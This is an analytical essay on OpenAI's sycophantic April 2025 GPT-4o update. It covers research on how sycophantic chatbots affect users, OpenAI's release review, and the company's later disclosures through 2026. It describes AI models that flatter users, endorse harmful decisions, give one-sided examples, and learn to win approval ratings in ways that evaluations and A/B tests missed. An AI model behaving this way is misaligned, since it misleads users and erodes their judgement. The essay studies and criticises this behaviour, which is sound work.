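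Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict they had been in and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. In half the conditions, the chatbot was sycophantic and endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. People who talked to it rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been than people who talked to a non-sycophantic chatbot. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the situation. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

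In one of those experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, making some replies warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make repairs, but whether the reply endorsed what they had done did. That supports the distinction between warmth and sycophancy, and suggests that making a model sound less warm would not fix the problem. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain the effect.

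*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational person who trusts the chatbot. Suppose that, after seeing evidence *d*₀, you give each possible explanation *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀), then tell the chatbot your guess, *h*\*. A neutral chatbot would give you an example drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws an example that fits your guess, from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), but you treat it as independent evidence and update your beliefs by Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the guesses people might make and the examples they would get, the probability of each explanation is still *p*(*h* | *d*₀) afterward. People as a group have learned nothing, but each person becomes surer of their first guess as they keep seeing examples that fit it.

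In one experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" feels confirmed on seeing 8, 10, 12, but 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is wrong. When the chatbot showed sequences from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose its own examples, only 5.9% did, and people's confidence rose about as much as it did with chatbots instructed to be sycophantic.

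People did slightly better (11.8%) with a version instructed to praise them enthusiastically. The damage therefore seems to come less from compliments than from one-sided examples, which a test for flattering language would miss. The confidence comparison is less reliable than the discovery-rate comparison, because 16.1% of people in the random condition left without giving a final rating.

A much broader experiment points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest, how much money to give away and where the stock market was heading. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for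 a person's leaning than against it, yet talking to it moved people away from their first leaning. The gap between people who had started on opposite sides was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among those who decided alone, and people became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's advice included enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its slant. This is good evidence that a mildly sycophantic chatbot can be better than none. But Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one, which is closer to what happens when an update changes a chatbot people already use. Conlon and Schwardmann's results on this comparison agree with theirs. The more sycophantic chatbot drew people away from their first leaning less than the ordinary one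 did, and its effect was indistinguishable from that of having no chatbot.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found smaller effects. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with four system prompts, ranging from an instruction to put accuracy first to one to agree even against the facts. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one version, and 198 others each got feedback from one version on emails they had written. There was no detectable difference between versions in how often people changed their minds or in the quality of the final emails, but with only about 50 people per version in each study, the experiments could have missed moderate effects. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the model with its default behavior.

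In Naveed and Fain's study, a simulated user kept pressing the models to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But people rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and rated the default about the same as the sycophantic ones. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like agreement up to roughly the level that chatbots already offer, and get little from more. A developer that trains a model on user ratings can't assume that users will rate it lower for giving in to them when they are wrong.

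### Was it a defect or a change of values?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy at the time of the update, and in February The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* had reported that the company wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. People have therefore disagreed about whether the update changed ChatGPT's values or was simply faulty.

There is a straightforward case for calling the update a defect, since OpenAI wanted one kind of behavior, got another and withdrew the update within days. Willison called it a "bug in ChatGPT's personality", and OpenAI's policy is to treat accidental contradictions of the Model Spec as serious bugs. The cause also looks like a fault in measurement rather than a change in what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as one sign of a good answer, but an answer can earn a thumbs-up without being good. Georgetown Law's *Tech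 Brief* includes this problem in its account of sycophancy, in which models exploit quirks in their human evaluators instead of improving their answers.

This comparison is flawed because a reward signal also trains the model. A developer that increases the weight on user approval is deciding how much approval should count against other things. OpenAI didn't intend the flattery, but it chose to add the signal, knowing that user approval could conflict with its other aims. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers had described the danger in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, wrote that weekend that the mistake wasn't unique to OpenAI, calling it "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls".

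Developers can test for sycophancy and refuse to release a model that fails, so "inevitable" is too strong. But Shear was right that the problem was wider than one update. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies on posts about conflicts in which Reddit users had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The experts in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) saw no easy fix. *Artificial Sweeteners* (Winecoff, 2025) objected to Altman's word "annoying" because it made a potentially serious problem sound like irritating cheerfulness.

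People who call the update a defect are comparing the model with what OpenAI intended, while people who call it a value change are comparing it with the previous version and saying that it now gave more weight to pleasing users and less to telling them the truth. Much of the disagreement disappears once this is clear, because an update can be both. The evidence suggests that this one was.

The label still affects how a company responds. A company that treats the change as a defect restores the old version and adds a test. If it thinks it has changed the model's values, it also has to ask who decided how much user approval should count, and whether users should have known. On April 29 OpenAI mostly discussed ChatGPT's "default personality", and one of its proposed remedies was to let users choose among several. That would help people who disagree about tone more than it would help the woman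 with the ice-cream shop, who might well choose a friendly personality and still want the warning about her savings.

The version that OpenAI restored, GG, is difficult to fit into the defect account. Altman had blamed the last couple of updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was among the versions he meant. Since March, OpenAI's leaders had been receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an earlier version would have lost gains in math, science and coding. If so, the company knew that GG was too sycophantic and accepted this for a time to keep those gains. That trade-off may have been reasonable while OpenAI worked on a better fix, but it told users only that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". Neither of its two posts gives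 a measurement of sycophancy for HH or GG, so users could not tell from them how much of the flattery remained.

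## How OpenAI's review judged the April update

OpenAI may have had no measurement of sycophancy to give, since it admitted in its May 2 post that none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked it. The post also describes how the company reviewed updates and why it released this one. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, predicted that people would cite the post as one of the best summaries of how developers make such decisions.

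### The stages of the review

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company took the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested them with some users, who liked the version called HH best. The table combines this account with OpenAI's own. A blocking test is one a model must pass before release.

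| Stage | What OpenAI checked | Blocking? | Used for routine updates? | Result in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Apparently not | Yes | "Generally looked good" |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | No | Yes | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, but OpenAI mainly just tracked hallucination and deception | Yes | No scores published, but HH was among the highest-scoring candidates |
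| Frontier-risk tests | Ability to cause severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Apparently | Only if the model might be at the frontier | None reported |
| Red teaming | Resistance to known harms, and possible new risks | Apparently | Only for frontier models and risky new products | None reported |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | No threshold published | Yes | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily |

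The offline evaluations produced the most surprising result, because they included tests of personality and still missed the flattery. OpenAI says the evaluations weren't broad or deep enough. It was already researching related problems, such as models that mirror their users and people who come to rely on a chatbot emotionally, but it hadn't yet made any of this work part of the release process.

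OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran frontier-risk tests or red teaming on this update. Under its own rules it had little reason to, since GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year and the product around it was familiar. But red teaming might well have helped. The user who pretended to have an eating disorder was testing the model much as a red team would, but after the update was public.

### How OpenAI sorted risks and updates

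OpenAI's post doesn't state a general rule for how much review an update should get, but it implies several.

The tests that could block a release mostly covered users who want to do harm. Someone who has stopped taking their medication isn't trying to misuse ChatGPT, and a reply congratulating them contains no dangerous information. OpenAI did test how its models answered questions about suicide and health, though it is unclear whether a poor result could stop a release. Those tests may also have missed people who announce a spiritual awakening without asking about their health. Probably none of the tests would have covered the woman with the ice-cream shop.

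OpenAI's review gave less weight to truthfulness. The company tested for deception and hallucination (presenting invented things as fact), but it used the results more to track overall progress than to block particular releases. A new version could therefore be released even if it was less truthful than the last one. A practical argument for this approach is that an unreliable test would delay good updates as well as bad ones, and OpenAI said it was still working to extend its tests' coverage. But the approach left the company without a firm check on truthfulness when it conflicted with pleasing users.

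Frontier-risk tests, which depended on how capable OpenAI thought a model might be, would probably have missed the flattery anyway. Georgetown Law points out that ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms.

OpenAI also based what it told the public on how big a change it expected, both when it used system cards and when it decided not to announce the April update in advance.

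So the rules for frontier tests, system cards and announcements all relied on a forecast of what an update would do. Such forecasts can work for intended effects. If engineers have done nothing that should improve a model's knowledge of biology, the model probably hasn't become much better at helping someone make a weapon. But forecasts leave out unintended effects. If a company classes four in five updates as minor, and unintended shifts are equally common in minor and major updates, then four in five of those shifts will arrive in updates that got the lighter review.

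Bigger changes to training probably have more side effects, so OpenAI could sort updates somewhat better if it looked at how much it had changed the training. The April update combined several training changes, so it wasn't small by that standard. OpenAI thought of it as subtle because of the result it expected.

In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Hullman (2025) thought it naive to assume that a model's personality can be separated from other safety risks. She wrote that people had already been discussing how chatbots can persuade users of false things, and that it should be common knowledge that small shifts in a complex system can have large effects. She partly defended OpenAI, writing that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than what could go wrong if a model supplies specific harmful information. That seems right, but it is also an argument against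 sorting updates by their expected effects, because it means OpenAI's forecasts were least reliable for changes in tone, which it also tested least formally.

### The decision to release it

OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether the "subjective flags of the expert testers" alone were enough reason to withhold an update that had scored well and pleased users. It released the model because of the users' reactions, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

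Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about the update. OpenAI said nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

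Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding. The difference still matters, because a vague sense that something is off is easier to overrule than a specific problem. The Times account has more detail and draws on several employees, but they spoke after they knew how the release had turned out.

Lambert explains why the numbers were persuasive. He estimates that a review like this produces hundreds of signals, and apart from the testers' doubts, the signals in this one looked strong. Researchers and engineers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. He also writes that models that feel odd are common, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Hullman doubts that experts' judgments of a model's personality are stable, or that they reveal much about how risky an update is.

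A reasonable argument against giving testers a veto is that if they find something slightly off in most new versions, they would block most updates, including the good ones. OpenAI's posts don't include how often testers had raised similar doubts before, or how those updates turned out. That information would help in judging whether OpenAI was right to overrule them, given what it knew in April.

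OpenAI's reason for overruling the testers is weaker, though. It used spot checks to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so good results on those tests are poor evidence that the testers were wrong. Willison thought the "biggest miss" was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the spot checks.

OpenAI also had more options than its account suggests. It could have delayed the update for a few days to test it for sycophancy. Georgetown Law lists two public collections of sycophancy tests, one from Anthropic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had already begun developing its own. Steven Adler, who formerly led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should have had such tests, but wondered what they would have shown. A simple test can miss subtle sycophancy, such as a one-sided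 choice of examples, but HH flattered people so openly that even a crude comparison with the previous version would probably have shown a difference.

### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

It might seem that OpenAI should have tried the update on more people before releasing it to everyone. That would have helped if the small test had given the wrong answer by chance. A new version's lead in an A/B test has roughly three parts:

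lead = effect of more useful answers + effect of flattery + chance

A larger test reduces only the random error. Suppose users see answers from both versions and pick one. The new version's slightly worse advice lowers its win rate by 2 percentage points, but its flattery raises it by 5, so in the long run it wins 53% of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the lead could still be due to chance. With 100,000, the standard error falls to about 0.16 points, and users almost certainly prefer the new version. But the test can't separate the loss from the gain, however many people take part, so a larger one would only have made OpenAI more confident in releasing the model.

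The A/B tests were also a poor check on the training because they relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as did the new reward signal. The tests also counted side-by-side choices, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of those. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether its answers are better or just more pleasing.

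In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, and trusted the sycophantic model more. Naveed and Fain found that people trusted their accuracy-first assistant less than the default one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

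The preference isn't uniform, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three large collections of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from two models, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable otherwise. The gap is only 8.6 points, and some of it is harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. But when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the gap rose to 23.4 points. In another collection, annotators from five countries slightly favored the less agreeable answer for the same kind of claim, with a gap of −2.3 points.

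Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the result depends on who judges and what they are asked to judge. Lambert quotes a related suggestion from the researcher John Schulman, that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. People rating ChatGPT's answers do both. The collections also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show whether Schulman is right, but it does suggest that OpenAI was asking people especially likely to reward agreement.

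OpenAI judged its A/B tests by aggregate metrics, which combine requests for code and recipes with messages from people in distress. A version's average could therefore rise if it handled most requests slightly better and a few much worse. Averaging may also explain why the trial users liked HH when so many people complained about it in public, since a minority can object strongly to a model that the average user mildly prefers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH.

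OpenAI also had a reason to be cautious about treating people's daily return to a model as a sign that it is good for them. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more.

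Finally, an A/B test compares a new version with the one other users have. In April that was presumably GG, the March version, which was already sycophantic. Even a test that measured flattery would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG. If a company makes several small changes in the same direction and compares each version only with the one before, it may never see a large difference.

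### How serious was the failure?

Georgetown Law's brief is the harshest of these assessments. It says OpenAI released the update "despite recognized issues". As context, it notes that many of the company's safety staff left in 2024, and that the Financial Times reported two weeks before the release that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. The brief doesn't show that either affected the April update. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and spending more time on the existing tests would not have made up for that. But more time might have let someone follow up on the testers' doubts, and McLaughlin had described the update as unusually quick.

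Georgetown Law also lists questions that OpenAI's posts leave open, including who authorized the release, what scores the update got and needed, and how OpenAI informed the people who had received the faulty replies. Restoring an earlier version improves later answers, but someone whom ChatGPT praised for stopping their medication may not know that the company has since disowned that kind of advice. OpenAI's two posts were public, but neither mentions contacting users individually. Legal proceedings may answer some of these questions. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI that June for records on sycophancy and other subjects.

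Lambert gives the fullest defense. He calls the review "fairly extensive" and its methods standard practice, and is impressed that such failures don't happen more often. He blames the model's sycophancy on an error in training and testing, and rejects the view, held by some respected people in the field, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. But he criticizes OpenAI for making its training more complicated faster than it expanded its tests.

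If OpenAI's review methods were standard, the company was not unusually careless, and other developers could easily make the same mistake. Practice was not entirely uniform, though, since Anthropic already had a test for sycophancy.

Lambert also says of the leading people who train models' behavior that keeping users coming back "isn't remotely on their radar." That is hard to reconcile with Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. But the people who train a model and the people who choose which version to release may have different aims. A company that makes many versions and picks the one people return to most can end up with a flattering model even if nobody trained it to hold users' attention. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that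 the company looks at return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

The best argument in OpenAI's favor is how quickly it acted. Lambert estimates that the episode lasted about three and a half days and thinks OpenAI responded very well. Willison, who had found the first explanation thin, compared the May 2 post to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. OpenAI argues that its tests will never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. A fast rollback does limit the harm from a fault that no test covers.

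But it works only if people notice the fault and complain, as they did about HH's crude flattery. They may be grateful for milder flattery instead. The people who had been emailing OpenAI's leaders since March were delighted with ChatGPT.

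## May 2025 to December 2026: what OpenAI reviewed and announced afterward

In its May 2 post, OpenAI also promised to change how it reviewed and announced updates. Outsiders can check the promises about announcements against a year and a half of public notices, but the promises about review are harder to check because companies rarely say which models they decided not to release.

### What OpenAI promised

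OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems could then block a launch, even if OpenAI could measure them only roughly and A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' feeling in April that HH was slightly off could have been enough to stop its launch.

OpenAI was also adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned to give spot checks more weight. It intended "in some cases" to have volunteers try a model before launch, in an additional "alpha" phase. Volunteers can describe what bothers them, which is more informative than a thumbs-down.

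In one passage, OpenAI said it would tell people about updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and explain their known limitations. In another, it said it would "try" to communicate subtle changes that could "meaningfully change" how people interact with ChatGPT. The second commitment is narrower because it covers only updates that someone at OpenAI has judged meaningful, and a judgment of that kind had left users uninformed in April.

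At first OpenAI followed the stricter wording. On May 12, it announced a change to GPT-4o's system prompt that was meant only to make ChatGPT use its image generator when someone asked for an image. Two days later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it pointed readers to a new Safety Evaluations Hub with detailed test results. Its June 7 note on voice mode, which warned about stray sounds, included a "Known Limitations" heading.

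### What the notices contain

The table lists the main later changes in how OpenAI's chat models answer. Most entries come from OpenAI's model release notes. The Independent reported the August 2025 change, and OpenAI described the August 2026 one in a system card. The wording of the October 2026 notice comes from *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* by Releasebot, a service that copies companies' notices.

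| Date | Layer changed | Stated effect | Test results given | Limitations given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2025 | Weights (o4-mini snapshot, withdrawn) | Better response length | More content flags, no figures | The reason for withdrawing it |
| August 2025 | Not stated | Warmer, friendlier GPT-5 | "No rise in sycophancy", no figures | None |
| October 3, 2025 | Weights and routing | Better answers to people in distress | GPT-5 Instant matches GPT-5 Thinking, no figures | None |
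| January 10 and February 3, 2026 (posted February 4) | Reasoning time | Faster responses | User preference and unspecified testing | One setting lowered by mistake |
| January 22, 2026 | System prompt | More conversational, adapts its tone better | None | None |
| February 10, 2026 | Not stated | More measured tone, clearer advice | None | None |
| March 3, 2026 | Weights (GPT-5.3 Instant) | More accurate, fewer caveats and dead ends | None | None |
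| March 16, 2026 | Not stated | Fewer teasers | None | None |
| May 28, 2026 | Not stated | Easier to read, fewer bullet points | None | Removes canvas, an editing window |
| August 6, 2026 | Weights (new chat versions of GPT-5.6) | More capable default models | Full system card | Worse on a self-harm test |
| October 29, 2026 | Not stated | More concise, less flattering GPT-6 | None | None, but lists who gets it |

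OpenAI eventually told the public about all of these, unlike some updates before May 2025, but it said much less about drawbacks. As of August 2026, the most recent limitations section in its model release notes was dated June 10, 2025, and listed features that o3-pro lacked. None of the release notes mention an alpha phase, so it is unclear how often OpenAI used one.

For five of the eleven rows, OpenAI didn't say whether it had retrained the model or changed something around it, such as the system prompt. The February 10 and May 28 updates also reached the API, where ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't apply, so they probably changed the weights.

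### 2025: a rollback, a warmer GPT-5 and rerouted conversations

OpenAI withdrew the o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was supposed to improve the length of the model's responses, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI didn't define these flags, but they are presumably marks that safety classifiers put on text that may break its rules. The model release notes hadn't mentioned the snapshot before, so their readers learned of it only when OpenAI announced the withdrawal.

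This time OpenAI caught a side effect without relying on users' screenshots. But an update meant to change length had also changed something that classifiers could detect, which is more evidence that an update's purpose is a poor guide to its effects. This kind of monitoring can also miss sycophancy. A classifier would probably not flag a reply that cheers on the woman with the ice-cream shop, because the reply contains nothing disallowed.

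By the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI had built the sycophancy test it lacked in April. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

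The A/B result is the more convincing of the two because OpenAI measured sycophancy in real conversations rather than whether users liked the answers. But both results depend on how well OpenAI's scoring detects sycophancy. If OpenAI used a similar grader for training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the gushing praise that the grader detects but not the one-sided examples that it misses.

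Many users found GPT-5 too formal, and OpenAI let people go back to GPT-4o, which GPT-5 was supposed to replace. Later in August, the company made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". The Independent quoted OpenAI as saying that the changes were subtle, that users would notice "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question", and that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy.

Of the notices about tone, this one came closest to what OpenAI had promised in May, because OpenAI announced a subtle change and reported the most relevant test. A figure would have made it more useful. OpenAI also compared the new personality only with the previous one, so a series of small increases could each pass as no real change. "Good question" is genuine only if the model says it about good questions, and a model that opens most of its answers that way is flattering people, even if only mildly.

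In September OpenAI changed which model answered some messages. It announced in a September 2 blog post that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Near the end of the month, some people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering them, and Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the routing on X. OpenAI first mentioned the routing in its model release notes on October 3, when it was already changing the routing again. It added that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active "when asked".

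OpenAI gave notice in advance on its blog, where most people would not see it. The switch was meant to help people in crisis, and a message about a change of model might feel cold to them. But someone in crisis is unlikely to ask which model they are talking to, and even less likely to have read the blog.

In an October 27 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI estimated that the retrained GPT-5 Instant gave undesirable answers 65% to 80% less often in several kinds of conversation related to mental health. The update had been reaching users for more than three weeks by then, and OpenAI's October 3 note about it had given no figures.

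The addendum was still a change of practice. The October update kept the model's name and added no major ability, so under the standards OpenAI described in May, it would have received only a line in the release notes. OpenAI published a safety report because the update was meant to change the model's behavior. It wanted the model to stop going along with people who were losing touch with reality, and it consulted mental health experts on how to do that. No such experts would have been looking for an unintended change of the same size in an update meant to improve formatting.

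In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and gave ChatGPT a more conversational tone, which it said would make it "more enjoyable to talk to". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had become strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and had openly rebelled when it changed. The update also added preset personalities such as "Friendly", "Professional" and "Candid" to existing ones such as "Cynic" and "Nerd". A wider choice of personalities was one of the remedies OpenAI had proposed in April. It also gave the company more to test, since a model that is candid in one preset may be sycophantic in another.

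### Early 2026: less thinking and a changing tone

OpenAI came closest to breaking its promise about notice when it twice cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time. It mentioned the cuts in the model release notes only when it corrected a mistake in the Extended setting, and might not have posted anything otherwise. It explained that it "periodically" adjusts default thinking times based on ongoing experiments. The release notes list no other such adjustment, so either there were none or OpenAI didn't think they needed a notice.

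OpenAI said it made the January cut because users prefer faster responses. That preference may partly reflect what is visible, since people can see how long an answer takes but often can't see an error that more reasoning would have prevented. Anyone who wants more reasoning can select a longer setting, but people who had already selected Extended got less reasoning than they had asked for.

The tone of GPT-5.2 Instant changed twice in 19 days. On January 22, OpenAI introduced a new system prompt to make the model more conversational and "better at adapting its tone contextually". The April 2025 system prompt had also told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone, and OpenAI removed that instruction when the flattery became obvious. The January instruction may be quite different, since adapting to context doesn't necessarily mean matching the user's tone. But OpenAI didn't include the instruction's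 text in its note, so readers couldn't compare the two.

On February 10, OpenAI announced that the model would be "more measured and grounded in tone". That sounds like a correction to the January change, though OpenAI didn't say so. It also said the model would more reliably put the most important information first when people ask for advice. If that worked, the woman with the ice-cream shop would read about her savings first.

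GPT-5.3 Instant followed on March 3, with fewer caveats in its answers. OpenAI wrote that problems of tone and flow "don't always show up in benchmarks" and that the update directly reflected user feedback. Both statements are probably true, and the same conditions led to the April 2025 failure, when OpenAI made a change that users had asked for in behavior that standard tests don't cover well. OpenAI now had a sycophancy test and may well have used it to check the update, but the note doesn't include a score.

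Thirteen days later, OpenAI reduced what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…", a familiar way to keep people reading online. OpenAI didn't say when the model had started using such phrasing, whether the March 3 update had caused it, or whether testers had noticed it. The Model Behavior team's complaint about HH in April 2025 had included a similar fault, the model's eagerness to keep the conversation going. OpenAI presented the reduction in teaser-style phrasing as an improvement, and users learned of the problem only from that announcement.

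GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model on May 5. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the model hallucinated less in medicine, law and finance. The model could also draw more on past chats, files and Gmail, at first only for paying subscribers. This feature warranted a separate sycophancy score because OpenAI had said a year earlier that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. OpenAI adjusted the model's style again on May 28.

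Perhaps none of these updates made the models more sycophantic. OpenAI could have shown whether they did by including sycophancy scores from before and after the update in each note.

### The August 2026 update and the promise to block launches

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new chat versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, for most paying users, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, for free users. The same day, it published a system card for the update, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which went well beyond a release note. OpenAI may have published the card as much because of the models' capabilities as their behavior, since it treated both models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, which requires special safeguards.

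The card includes a test relevant to the harms of 2025. A simulated user, designed to be difficult, holds a long conversation with the model about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and a grader checks each of the model's messages against OpenAI's policies. A model that follows the policies at first but gradually gives in to the user would fail, though it might pass a test of a single reply. Sol did about as well as its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance, but significantly worse on self-harm. OpenAI had also tried the model on real users and seen no increase in undesirable responses on any of these subjects. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the two results differed.

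In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. In this case, an online test looked good and OpenAI launched despite a bad result on an imperfect measurement. It had made a similar choice in April 2025 and later regretted it.

The April A/B test, however, measured how much users liked the model, while this online test measured harmful responses. OpenAI also built the simulated conversations around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so they exaggerate how often models give bad responses. It disclosed the bad result on the day of the launch, but it had not done the same with the testers' doubts about HH.

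How reassuring the online test is depends on its size, which OpenAI didn't report in its discussion of the results. Suppose the old model gives 20 harmful responses about self-harm per million conversations and the new one gives 25. With a million conversations in each group, the expected difference is 5, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(20 + 25) ≈ 6.7, so the test would usually miss the increase. With 100 million in each group, the counts would be about 2,000 and 2,500, and chance would typically produce a difference of only about 67. A larger test wouldn't have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing, but it would help here because this test counts harmful responses. ChatGPT has enough users for a test of that size, but OpenAI's usual A/B tests include only a "small number" of them, which might not be enough.

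The update also had large benefits. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, Sol scored 54.0 after an adjustment for length, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also found that Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts. The Decoder cautioned that free users would get a weaker model, since small models tend to make more mistakes. Luna scored lower than Sol on HealthBench Professional, at 44.1, but still beat the model it replaced. Far more people ask ChatGPT about their health than talk to it about harming themselves, so withholding the update would have left many people with worse answers.

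That may justify the decision, but OpenAI didn't defend it that way. It reported the regression and the gains in separate chapters and didn't say how large a regression would have stopped the launch. Without a threshold, the company can promise to block launches and still decide each case as it likes.

Sycophancy is largely missing from the card. The chapters on safety, robustness, health and hallucination contain no score for it, although the test of emotional reliance covers related behavior. In its announcement of the update, OpenAI described a model that corrects users when simply agreeing with them wouldn't be useful. That claim concerns the same behavior that went wrong in April 2025, which OpenAI had already measured for the GPT-5 card.

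The card also makes it hard to follow a model's behavior over time. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, which may have changed since launch, and warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores between cards. These precautions are sound because the tests change, but they prevent outsiders from adding up small regressions from one card to the next.

### Less flattery, for some users

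GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's ordinary chats on October 7, 2026. Three weeks later, according to Releasebot's copy of the notice, OpenAI updated it to give more concise responses and "reduce overly flattering language". The update applied to signed-out users and to people on the Free plan or Go, the cheapest paid plan. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed the model that takes over when they reach their message limit, but not their main GPT-6 model.

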